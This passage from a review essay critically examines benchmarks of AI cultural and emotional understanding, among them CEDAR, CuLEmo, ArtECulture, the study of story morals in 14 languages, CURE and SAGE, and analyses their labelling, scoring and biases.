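One way to reduce the cost is to have people define the criteria once and then apply them to many models. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google, including Qadri, take this approach in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026). They divide cultural intelligence into sensing whether a request depends on culture, working out which culture is relevant, and giving a fluent answer. A request for a typical breakfast depends on culture, unlike a request for the boiling point of water. A fluent answer must be accurate and rich, meaning that it reflects the variety within a culture. The framework is a plan for measurement, and its hardest parts still need data.

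An early attempt to score richness shows how difficult it is. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human raters scored eight models separately for the truth and the richness of their answers about the Igbo of Nigeria. The two scores were almost identical. The researchers argue that this is how cultural knowledge works, since detail built on a false premise has no depth. That explains why false answers weren't rich, but not why true answers were hardly ever thin. A more likely reason is that each question asked about one specific, checkable thing, which left little room for a richer answer. An answer to a more open question, such as why a man bets on the weaker bird, could easily be true but shallow.

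Kumbale, Dixit and Dev (2026) try to score what people find important. They asked people in nine countries open-ended questions about their culture and turned the replies into a list of weights for each country. They then compare these weights with the emphasis in a model's output. In a hypothetical country where people give family a weight of 40% and monuments 5%, a model that gives monuments 30% would be describing the country as a tourist would. This method lets respondents choose the categories, which answers one of Qadri and colleagues' main objections. However, it still reduces a country to one set of weights, which can show that family matters but not what people mean by it.

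Language models could do some of the interpretive work. Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026) propose this for the anthropology of food, where ethnographers cannot study every cuisine in depth. Testing models this way is circular, because the interpreting model may share the blind spots of the model being tested.

Schmer-Galunder raises a more basic objection, that turning values into numbers to optimise can destroy what made them matter. In a mild case, a model trained to score well on richness might learn to add festivals and proverbs to every reply, much as GPT-4o mini had its imaginary Japanese employee bow. Human raters from the culture would probably notice, but their scores would reflect it only if the criteria let them mark an answer down for too many cultural references.

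The most workable compromise may be to hold workshops to find out what matters, have a larger group of local raters apply those criteria to each new model, and publish how much the raters disagree as well as their average. That would cost more than an answer key and would still miss much of what Geertz saw in Bali. CEDAR, the benchmark introduced in *Tears or Cheers?*, still uses a fixed answer key, but its questions are about which emotion a scene would evoke in people from a given culture.

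## Testing whether models know how a scene feels in another culture

Dai and colleagues built CEDAR to test models on the emotions that situations evoke in people. They think other tests, including Ramezani and Xu's test of moral norms and the personality scenes of CulturalPersonas, overlook these emotions. In one of CEDAR's scenes, you finish your urgent tasks early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues work. Most speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili said they would feel amusement, while most Japanese speakers said embarrassment.

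The best of the 17 models tested matched the majority of native speakers on fewer than half of the scenes. This seems to support the criticism, although part of the shortfall comes from how Dai and colleagues chose and labelled the scenes, and native speakers often disagree with the majority too.

### Earlier tests of emotion

ArtELingo, a dataset from 2022, collected reactions to paintings from speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic, who each chose one of nine emotion labels and explained the choice. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *ArtECulture* that a majority of the English speakers agreed on an emotion for only 43% of the images, and a majority of the Arabic speakers for only 40%. About 80% of the images were of Western art. Models had to write a caption that fitted a given emotion, so the task did not test whether they could predict the emotion.

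In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) put 19 questions about feelings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They either asked in English and added a sentence such as "You live in Japan", or translated the question and named no country. When the question was about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4's English reply described feeling nervous, while its Japanese reply described expecting a fun and exciting experience. Two volunteers per language rated how well the replies fitted a native speaker. They rated the Chinese and Japanese replies lower than the English ones about the same countries, though with so few raters this is only suggestive.

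*CuLEmo* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test, with 400 questions such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter. At least five people from each of six countries (Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States) answered with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer became the correct one. GPT-4 got 65% right for Mexico in Spanish, but only 40% for India in Hindi.

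The highest score for any country was 72%, by the small model Ministral 8B on the German questions. But 87% of the German labels are "neutral", so a program that always answers "neutral" would beat every model tested. A model can therefore score well on these questions by rarely predicting any emotion, even if it knows little about how Germans feel.

In Belay and colleagues' tables, naming the country in a local-language prompt raised scores by an average of one point over ten models and five languages, and GPT-4's score in Hindi fell from 41% to 40%. Their text contradicts this, saying that naming the country helps a great deal in such prompts and reporting a gain of 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi.

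### How the researchers built CEDAR

In CuLEmo, many questions have the same answer in several countries, so a model can do well without adapting to any of them. Dai and colleagues wanted only scenes that feel different in different cultures, and they used language models to find them:

1. They collected sentences about customs and social situations from existing sources, including CulturalBench and a Japanese set of ethical scenarios.
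2. GPT-4.5 turned these into about 42,000 short scenes, each with a question about how a character feels. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote them to address the reader as "you" and removed words that gave the emotion away. The researchers then filtered out scenes that were toxic or had no social content.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 answered each scene as a native speaker of each of the seven languages. The researchers dropped scenes on which the three models all disagreed, and scenes for which the models' majority answer was the same in every language. About 7,000 remained.
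4. For some scenes, students found a picture online or had a Gemini model generate one, and GPT-4.5 cut whatever the picture already showed from the text. The researchers dropped a scene if GPT-4.5 gave the same answer without the picture.
5. They grouped similar scenes and kept the one in each group whose emotions differed most between languages.
6. GPT-4.5 translated the English scenes into the other six languages, and native speakers checked the translations.
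7. At least five native speakers of each language chose one of 14 emotions for each scene. The majority choice became the correct answer, and two more people voted if there was no majority.

The result is 1,166 text scenes and 400 scenes with pictures. Each exists in seven languages, which makes 10,962 items.

Some items are themselves close to factual tests, despite the criticism of such tests. In one scene, you enjoy spicy rice and soup made with pork. The correct answer is disgust in Arabic and contentment in the other six languages. A model can work this out from knowing that most Arabic speakers are Muslims. The office scene is a better example of what Dai and colleagues were looking for, because no widely known rule gives the answer.

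Translation also causes the problem that Lee and colleagues raised about Thanksgiving stories. In another scene, a host shows you how to eat with your right hand, and you try it for the first time. When this scene is translated into Hindi, a Hindi speaker who has eaten this way since childhood has to imagine being a foreigner.

### How 17 models scored

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average over the seven languages for four of the strongest, along with two ways of answering without reading the scene.

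| | Text | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 39.7% |
| Always "contentment" | 18.5% | 28.0% |
| Guessing among 14 emotions | 7.1% | 7.1% |

A score of 41% is respectable compared with random guessing, but much less so compared with always answering "contentment", the most common label on the picture items. In some languages, the margin over always giving the same answer is very small. On the 1,166 Japanese text scenes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.6%, while always choosing "embarrassment", the correct answer for 326 of them, would score 28.0%.

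The test prompts never mention a culture. They present the scene and ask for the emotion that best matches it, so the language is the only clue to which culture is meant. Earlier research found that models often have local knowledge but fail to use it when language is the only clue, so these scores do not show how much the models know about each culture. Dai and colleagues mentioned a native speaker in the prompts they used to filter the scenes. Running the test with that wording would show how much of the shortfall comes from missing knowledge.

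There is also no score for human outsiders. If British people could guess the Japanese majority answer only 30% of the time, a model that scored 36% would be doing well. *MemeBridge* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. Chinese participants and four models labelled the emotions in American memes, and two of the models, Qwen and GLM, did significantly better than the participants.

### Valence, arousal and two measures of bias

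Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Fear is unpleasant and activated, while contentment is pleasant and calm. Havaldar and colleagues used these dimensions to compare how an older language model represented pride and shame in English and Japanese. Psychological research predicts that pride will be more pleasant and more activated in English than in Japanese. The model represented English pride as slightly more pleasant, but not as more activated.

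Dai and colleagues divided their 14 emotions into four quadrants:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | amusement, happiness, surprise | anger, disgust, fear, pain |
| Low arousal | awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy | embarrassment, sadness |

They then measured bias in two ways. Prediction propensity is the number of times a model predicts an emotion, divided by the number of times it is the correct answer. Quadrant bias is the number of predictions in a quadrant minus the number of correct answers there, as a percentage of all items. With ten invented scenes, the calculation looks like this:

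| Emotion | Correct answers | Predictions | Propensity | Quadrant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | +20% |
| Fear | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | +10% |
| Embarrassment | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −10% |
| Contentment | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −20% |

This imaginary model predicts high-arousal emotions six times when only three are correct. The real models mostly erred in the same direction. On the text scenes, GPT-4o's quadrant bias was +14.2% for pleasant, activated emotions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was +10.6% for unpleasant, activated ones.

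Neither propensity nor quadrant bias shows whether a model matched the right emotion to each scene. Suppose the correct answers to four scenes are contentment, contentment, embarrassment and embarrassment, and a model answers embarrassment, embarrassment, contentment and contentment. Both propensities are 1 and both quadrant biases are 0, yet every answer is wrong. Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had a nearly perfect propensity of 1.01 for contentment on the text scenes, but its average accuracy was only 36.7%.

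The finding about arousal also depends on the researchers' decision to class embarrassment as low in arousal, although embarrassed people often blush and feel their hearts race. Embarrassment is a very common label on the text scenes, and GPT-4o chose it only 0.64 times as often as it was the correct answer. By a rough calculation from the published ratios, the excess of high-arousal answers on these scenes is about 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Claude. If embarrassment counted as high in arousal, the excess would fall to less than 6 points for GPT-4o and about 12 for Claude, so some bias would remain.

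The same choice affects the most striking result for a single language. On the Japanese text scenes, the models predicted unpleasant, calm emotions too rarely, with a shortfall equal to about 20% of all items. Dai and colleagues conclude that models fail to grasp the subdued emotions typical of Japan. But 82% of the unpleasant, calm labels in Japanese are embarrassment and the rest are sadness, so the result is mainly about embarrassment.

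The translation of "embarrassment" may matter too, because the Japanese option in the test prompts, *hazukashisa*, also covers shame and shyness. If the annotators chose from the same list, some may have picked it for a feeling that an English speaker would not call embarrassment. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Spanish option, *vergüenza*, also covers shame, and Spanish speakers chose it for only 187 scenes.

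### Which scenes the filter removes

The filter in step 3 kept a scene only if the models' answers differed between languages. Suppose Japanese people would feel embarrassed to be praised in front of their colleagues, and Americans would feel happy. If all three models answer "happiness" in every language, the filter removes the scene because it looks culturally neutral, even though the models have made the error that several studies of moral norms suspected, homogenisation. CEDAR therefore probably contains too few such cases.

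The filter has the opposite effect on stereotypes, because it keeps a scene if the models wrongly predict that Japanese people would feel embarrassed and everyone else happy. The native speakers may then all choose happiness, and the procedure as described does not remove the scene if they do. One published example, about receiving gifts at your engagement, is labelled happiness in Chinese, English, Japanese and Spanish. CEDAR therefore cannot show whether models flatten cultural differences more often than they exaggerate them.

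Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped filter the scenes and were also among the 17 models tested. This may have raised their scores, because the researchers selected scenes on which these models tend to change their answers between languages, or lowered them if those changes were often stereotypes. Gemini came first on both parts of the test. Repeating the selection with three other models would show whether Gemini still comes first.

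### How often native speakers agree with the key

No model can be expected to score 100% if people from the same culture disagree. Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers of each language label a sample of the items, and compared their labels with the answer key. Their average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was about 0.74 on text and 0.63 with pictures across the languages. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but this suggests that a typical native speaker would get very roughly 74% and 63%, well above the best model's 47% and 41%.

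They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On text it ranges from 0.79 to 0.93, which is hard to believe because at least one annotator gave a valid minority answer on 6,477 of the 8,162 text items (79%). If five people labelled each item, at most 80% of their choices on those items match the key. Even if everyone agreed on the remaining items, the overall share could not exceed 84%, and it would be lower if some items had more than one dissenter. Chen and colleagues found an alpha of only about 0.31 among people who share a native language, but they used paintings, which leave more room for interpretation than a story does.

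Some of the differences between languages may also be noise. If five Japanese speakers choose contentment by three votes to two, another five might choose happiness. Dai and colleagues would need a second group of annotators for each language to show that labels differ more between languages than between two groups who speak the same language.

Different labels can also reflect a small difference in feeling. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that people may agree on valence but choose different labels because a feeling lies near the boundary between two categories. When the correct label is contentment, CEDAR counts happiness as just as wrong as disgust.

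The labels also record what people expect to feel in an imagined scene. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* combines data from more than 31,000 people and finds that cultures differ more in the feelings people ideally want to have than in those they report having. Some of CEDAR's annotators may have chosen the emotion they consider appropriate. A model that predicts those answers would have learned something about Japanese ideals, which could be useful, but it might not predict how a particular Japanese user feels.

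Dai and colleagues acknowledge that CEDAR favours scenes with a clear consensus, and they rescored four models on the text scenes, counting the two most common labels as correct. This method still relies on a fixed answer key. They write that the models still do better in Western languages, which is true of English but not always of Spanish. GPT-4o's F1 was higher in Hindi (0.68) and Arabic (0.67) than in Spanish (0.65), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse in Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese.

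### Tests without a majority label

Ratings can preserve disagreement that a majority vote discards. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that connect people with others, such as friendly feelings and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, and European Americans said the reverse.

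Six models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions as members of each group, 190 times per prompt. All six gave higher ratings to the connecting emotions for both groups, which was wrong for the European Americans, even though the models were presumably trained on far more text by Americans than by Mexicans or Chileans. Their answers also varied much less than people's did, and raising the models' randomness hardly helped. One of the paper's tables lists anger as a connecting emotion and guilt as an assertive one, but this is probably a misprint, since the researchers report that their analysis reproduced the human findings.

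Models can also be tested against the emotion a person reported. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) used 5,250 real events that students in 15 countries had described in the 1990s, each linked to an emotion such as shame or joy. Six models, including GPT-4o, had to name the emotion while playing a person from each country. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 76%, and the assigned nationality made little difference. The country the event came from mattered more, and events from China and Zambia were the hardest for every model.

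The study shows that a model can misread people from some countries more often than others, even when it is told exactly what happened to them. It does not show that the models adapt badly, because the correct answer stays the same whatever role the model plays. When a model plays an Indian reading about a Swiss student's experience, the correct answer is still what the Swiss student felt. If an Indian would feel something else, a model that gave that answer would lose points.

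### When English prompts work better

Dai and colleagues also varied the language of the prompt for two models. On the Japanese picture items, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.46% with Japanese prompts, 39.30% with Arabic prompts and 44.14% with English ones. Other emotion tests show a similar pattern for some languages but not for others:

| Test and model | Target group | Local-language prompt | English prompt |
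|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR with pictures, Gemma 3 27B | Japanese speakers | 30% | 44% |
| CuLEmo, GPT-4 | Ethiopia | 29% | 54% |
| CuLEmo, GPT-4 | Mexico | 65% | 64% |
| ArtECulture, Qwen3.6-27B | Chinese speakers | 39% | 50% |
| ArtECulture, Qwen3.6-27B | Arabic speakers | 38% | 38% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise found that all six of their models matched Latin Americans better when the prompts were in English instead of Spanish.

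Weak language skills are a likely explanation for Amharic, the main language of the Ethiopian questions, but they explain less about Japanese, which appears in far more training text. Dai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese prompt may bring out stereotypes about Japan, but they do not test this. The answer options may also be a cause, because they change with the prompt. The Japanese option for amusement, *tanoshimi*, also means enjoyment or something to look forward to, so a model may choose it for any pleasant scene. Combining Japanese instructions with English answer options would help separate these explanations.

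### Newer models and the reasons behind an answer

Results from 2026 suggest the problem persists in newer models. Chen and colleagues built ArtECulture from the ArtELingo images on which a majority agreed within each language group, and added more non-Western art. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, with 49.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.9% and GPT-5.5 44.1%. Every model did best on English speakers' reactions, and nearly all did worst on Arabic speakers'.

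Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B on CEDAR's picture items in English, Chinese and Arabic. It scored 28.7%, slightly below the 29.3% that a program would get by always answering "contentment". In Chinese it scored 13.8%, about half of what the smaller and older Qwen3-VL-8B scored in Dai and colleagues' tests, so differences in prompts or scoring may partly explain the low result.

Training on the ArtECulture labels raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on new paintings from 44.8% to 68.5% and its score on CEDAR's pictures to 42.5%. Its accuracy on Chinese speakers' reactions to the paintings reached 76.9%. On average, 76.3% of the Chinese annotators' votes went to the majority emotion, so the trained model matched the majority about as often as the annotators did.

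However, the model's explanations got worse. For 100 paintings, native speakers compared the explanations it gave before and after training. Chinese speakers preferred the old explanation in 76% of comparisons and the new one in 13%. Arabic and English speakers also preferred the old ones. After training, the model might justify the correct emotion by saying only that the rocks and trees were very detailed. Chen and colleagues suspect the training method caused this, because the model saw several different explanations for each painting and learned to write short ones that would fit any of them.

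## Open-ended tests of interpretation

After training on ArtECulture, a model picked the right emotion more often but explained it worse. A test that records only the choice would have missed the worse explanations, so some researchers ask models to write an interpretation instead of choosing one. The strongest models' interpretations are close to people's, and readers even prefer them, but they vary much less between languages than people's do. It is less clear how much this difference has to do with culture. Written answers also need a grader, usually another language model, and people often disagree with its judgements about culture.

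### The moral of the same story in 14 languages

Two people can read the same fable and draw different lessons from it. One may conclude from the ant and the grasshopper that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared models with people on this task without using an answer key:

1. They chose one novel from each of 14 countries and took its plot summary from Wikipedia. The languages were Arabic (Egypt), Czech, Dutch, English (United States), French, German, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese (Brazil) and Swedish.
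2. Translation software put each summary into the other 13 languages, which made 196 texts.
3. Three people from the matching region wrote a moral for each text, which gave 588 human morals.
4. Seven models wrote one moral for each text. The prompt told them to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country.
5. Three programs scored how similar each pair of morals was in meaning, in the same way as for the free-text replies in CulturalPersonas. A score of 1 means practically the same, and a score near 0 means unrelated.

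| Author of the morals | Similarity to human morals in the same language | Similarity to the author's (or other people's) morals in other languages | Cohen's d, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| Aya (35B) | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
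| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Aya (8B) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for the stories were more similar to people's morals than people's morals were to each other. Both models are much older than the best models of December 2026. Wu and Piper suggest that the models' morals may lie near the middle of the human ones. That would raise their average similarity, just as choosing the middle of the scale raised the fit to individual Europeans, so the result doesn't show that the models understood the stories better than people did.

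The models' morals were also much more alike between languages than the human ones. GPT-4o gave 14 morals for the Dutch novel, a detective story, and 12 of them mention justice. A Czech reader wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake", and a Korean reader wrote "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy".

Wu and Piper write that nearly all the models varied less than people, and that two of the smaller ones varied more. They attribute the exceptions to poor answers, since these models' morals were also less like the human ones. That is plausible, because nonsensical answers would differ between languages without showing any cultural sensitivity. Phi-3's Arabic moral for the detective story, for example, begins "Sweetness attracts the enemy, for the most truthful flows smoothly". But their table of effect sizes, summarised above, contains no exceptions, and their conclusion says that all the models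 varied less than people. The table also shows Phi-3's morals as slightly more alike than Gemini's, which is hard to reconcile with examples like the Arabic one.

### Individual differences and cultural differences

The large gap between people and models may have little to do with culture. Different people wrote the morals in each language, while GPT-4o wrote all of its own. Morals from people who share a language were hardly more alike (0.43) than morals from people who don't (0.42), so almost all of the human variation in this experiment is between individuals. One person who read the story in 14 languages would presumably also give similar morals each time.

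To isolate the effect of culture, Wu and Piper would need several morals from each model for the same text. Suppose GPT-4o's morals had a similarity of 0.69 within a language and 0.68 between languages. The difference of 0.01 would be the same as for people, so GPT-4o would adapt to culture as much as people do, even though its morals would vary less than those of a group of people.

The human difference of 0.01 is uncertain. Wu and Piper give it a p-value of 0.054 in one place and 0.005 in another. Two of the three similarity programs compared morals in their original languages, so a shared language may have raised some scores regardless of meaning. Wu and Piper found no significant effect of translating the stories, but the standard error of that estimate was 0.021, so the test could easily have missed an effect larger than the 0.01 cultural difference.

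The instructions also differed. Both people and models had to state the story's central lesson, but the models also had to reflect values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture", which encourages conventional morals. When the researchers translated the instructions into the local language, Gemini's morals varied more between languages and GPT-4o's varied less, but both still varied less than people's.

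### What text similarity captures and misses

Text similarity scores can detect the same idea in different words, even across two languages, but they are worse at separating different claims about the same subject. For the Korean novel, Gemini's moral in German was that one must make sacrifices for others, while its moral in Hungarian was that those who make sacrifices have obligations. These are different claims, yet their similarity score was 0.88. Wu and Piper acknowledge that nobody checked the scores for these morals against human judgement.

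How the researchers prepared the morals may also have affected the scores. They used GPT-4o to correct the grammar and to translate the morals into English for the one program that reads only English. They also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they suspected that AI had helped write them. One of these was "Letting go of the one you love can be the greatest act of love", which closely resembled GPT-4o's own moral. Removing conventional morals like this could make people look more original than they are, but the direction of the results did not change when the researchers put the removed morals back.

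Wu and Piper also ran a survey that does not depend on similarity scores. Readers in all 14 languages made about 2,100 choices between two morals for a story. They preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. Among human morals, they strongly preferred those written for the story in question, and slightly preferred those by people from their own region. The preference for GPT-4o does not show that homogenisation is harmless, because a reader who sees one good moral cannot tell that readers in other countries get nearly the same one.

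Finally, GPT-4o and Gemini labelled the morals with the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Both graders found that the models' morals put more weight than people's on common values such as security and benevolence, and less on rarer ones such as power and hedonism. The instruction to reflect widely accepted values may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini found none in only 4.8%. Using a single grader would have hidden how much this result depends on the choice of model.

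### Turning thick description into a score

In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) tried to turn thick description into a scored test. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on situations where someone does something that may or may not be acceptable locally. In the "thin" version, the model only judges whether the act is acceptable, while in the "thick" version it also has to explain its judgement or give advice.

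The standard comes from norms recorded in four datasets. Three of these already existed, and a language model helped turn an older collection of cultural statements into the fourth, which covers 145 countries. GPT-5 graded the written answers, using a different score for each dataset:

| Score | What a good answer does | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | states every essential part of the recorded norm | 0.40–0.55 |
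| Specificity | gives the norm of a subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious minority | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | explains what a symbol means in the culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | connects the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo's results only partly support their conclusion that thin tests systematically overestimate models' cultural competence. The models' judgements were usually less accurate overall in the thick version, but when the researchers gave each type of judgement equal weight, the average F1 was higher in the thick version (0.74) than in the thin one (0.67). The low scores for explanations don't settle the question either, because they measure something different from the accuracy of judgements. A model may judge an act correctly, explain it sensibly and still lose the point for coverage by leaving out a qualification.

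Under the coverage rule, GPT-5 is allowed to accept an answer only if it matches or paraphrases the recorded norm, including its scope and qualifiers. An anthropologist who understood a custom better than whoever recorded it could therefore fail. The answers are free text, but much of the factual test remains, because the key is fixed and whoever recorded the norm has already interpreted the custom.

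Three trained annotators checked 400 of the graded answers. Their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.72 to 0.81, so GPT-5 applies the rubric much as they do. But they used the same rubric, and three people cannot know the norms of 145 countries from experience, so the check can't show whether local people would find the high-scoring answers perceptive. GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed strongly in 78 cases, most often over fine distinctions between subgroups, where a grader most needs local knowledge.

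### Cross-cultural scenes with expert rubrics

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test in which experts both set the standard and graded the answers. Four academics, in fields from conceptual history to psychology, selected and checked 210 concepts using scholarship from within each culture. One is the Chinese *yuan*, which has no real Spanish equivalent, though a careless translator might render it as *destino* (destiny). SAGE puts these concepts into 15 kinds of scene, such as a reading group whose members interpret the butterfly in a poem differently. Experts scored the written answers from 0 to 100 for cultural nuance, fit with the context and coherence.

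GPT-4o had the highest average score, with 0.41 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish. But only 780 of the 4,530 items require a written answer, and the published scores combine these with multiple-choice and true-or-false items. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well a model interprets a scene in its own words.

Some of the scores probably have nothing to do with culture. One small Llama model averaged 0.04 in Chinese. About a fifth of the test items were true-or-false, so guessing on those alone would earn roughly 0.10. Guo and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, so the model may have scored this low because it often failed to answer in the required form.

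The answer options also contain a cultural assumption. Guo and colleagues sorted possible replies by attitude. They rate a reply as low-risk if it politely asks what a symbol means in the other person's culture, and as high-risk if it calls the symbolism outdated. A model could choose the polite question every time without knowing what a butterfly symbolizes in any culture. Curiosity is good advice for a guest, but it is also a cultural norm, and people in some settings may find it more awkward to be questioned about their beliefs than to be contradicted.

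In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues added a detailed explanation of the concept to the prompt, and GPT-4o's score for metaphor and symbolism in Chinese rose from 0.45 to 0.93. They suggest that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. However, the explanation supplies that knowledge, so a model that lacked it would also improve.

### Names and wording that reveal the language

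An open-ended answer can also look more culturally grounded than it is. A model asked for a story about a teacher may write about Monsieur Léon and his croissant when prompted in French, and about Ms Brown and her apple pie when prompted in English, but otherwise tell the same story.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the cultural details in models' outputs match the language of the text. The study collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations, many of them stories and news reports, from 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, in English, French and Chinese. Language models picked out cultural details from these outputs, such as apple pie or an abacus, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated from 1 to 7 how relevant each detail was to the English, French and Chinese contexts. The details scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context that matched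 the text's language than for the other two.

That looks like strong cultural adaptation. The researchers then trained a simple program to guess the language in which a model had produced each detail, and took away clues one at a time:

| Version of the detail | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| English translation with names masked | 55.8% |
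| Guessing at random | 33.3% |

About two thirds of the program's advantage over random guessing disappeared. The result for the original wording means little, because any Chinese character reveals the language, whatever it refers to. The masked result is also an imperfect measure of culture. Masking hides names like "Ms Brown", but it can also lower the result by hiding real cultural content, such as the Mid-Autumn Festival or the names of buildings and works of art. Translations may also keep traces of the original wording, which would raise the result.

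The experiment covers only the 6.6% of stories and news reports that contained a detail meeting the researchers' criteria, and the program received these details one by one, without the plot. A story in which a nurse defers to her mother-in-law might be culturally specific without containing any such detail. Feng and colleagues show that names and wording can be mistaken for cultural understanding, but they do not show how much understanding the full stories contain.

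Jain and Chopra had a model match translated advice to a culture, but names or places in the advice may have helped it, which weakens their evidence. Their prompt also gives the model only six cultures to choose from, including "African" and "Jewish". A Swahili answer could therefore count as culturally distinctive even if nothing in it distinguishes Kenya from Senegal.

### Which country a model chooses

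The language of a prompt also affects which places a model writes about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 open questions in 24 languages. They asked, for example, what values shape family life, and told the models to choose which place to write about. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the answers were about a country where the language of the prompt is official. Otherwise the models most often chose Japan or the United States. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

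Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared open-weight models before and after instruction training, in English only. The base models spread their choices more evenly. In the OLMo models, most of the concentration on a few countries appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example replies. So the concentration may come more from those examples than from the base models' training text.

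But the favourite country depends on the question. In *DiSCo* (2026), six mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. They picked the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time. When a model has to pick a place for an example, it may favour a country with famous traditions, such as Japan, without treating that country's customs as the norm. On questions about institutions, seven models assumed American ones in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts, according to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026).

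### Richer answers, less certain grades

Free writing can reveal biases that direct questions miss. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but that six of the eight shifted towards men when they wrote media texts in local languages. The largest shift was in Hindi. Free writing doesn't always show more bias, however. In English, the models in Feng and colleagues' study matched occupations to stereotyped genders much more strongly when they completed a sentence than when they wrote a story.

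Gender is also easy to grade. Feng and colleagues' automated labels for the main character's gender agreed with human labels in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the language. Identifying the country in an answer is similarly simple, and the model Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used for this was right 98% of the time when checked.

Judging whether a detail is culturally relevant is much harder. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between automated and human ratings in Feng and colleagues' study was only 0.28, and agreement between native speakers of the same language was only 0.38. A better grading model could not fix this, because there is no settled human judgement for it to reproduce. Some of the disagreement may come from careless rating, but some probably reflects real differences in judgement, which critics of factual tests want researchers to record.

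In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could help write and process thick descriptions in large numbers, work that until now only people could do. The descriptions would stay in words and allow several interpretations. By their standard, a coverage score of 0.55 is again a thin description, since it omits everything the answer said about the custom. But a developer choosing between ten models needs some way to compare them, and thousands of careful descriptions do not produce a ranking.

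Readers from the culture could do more of the grading. Wu and Piper collected about 2,100 judgements in 14 languages, so this is feasible. But they asked readers which moral better captured the story's lesson, which favours general, well-written sentences. They did not ask whether the moral sounded like something people in the reader's country would say. A moral could win that comparison in all 14 languages and still sound foreign to readers in most of them.

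## Evidence from real conversations and from users

All the tests described so far use questions written by researchers. Researchers can instead study what people choose to ask a model and how it replies. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines 309,815 such conversations in 20 languages. Claude's replies expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, but it is unclear why, or whether the difference suits the users. A separate experiment with Indian and American writers found that a model's suggestions can also change what people write.

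### How Anthropic reduced 3,307 values to four axes

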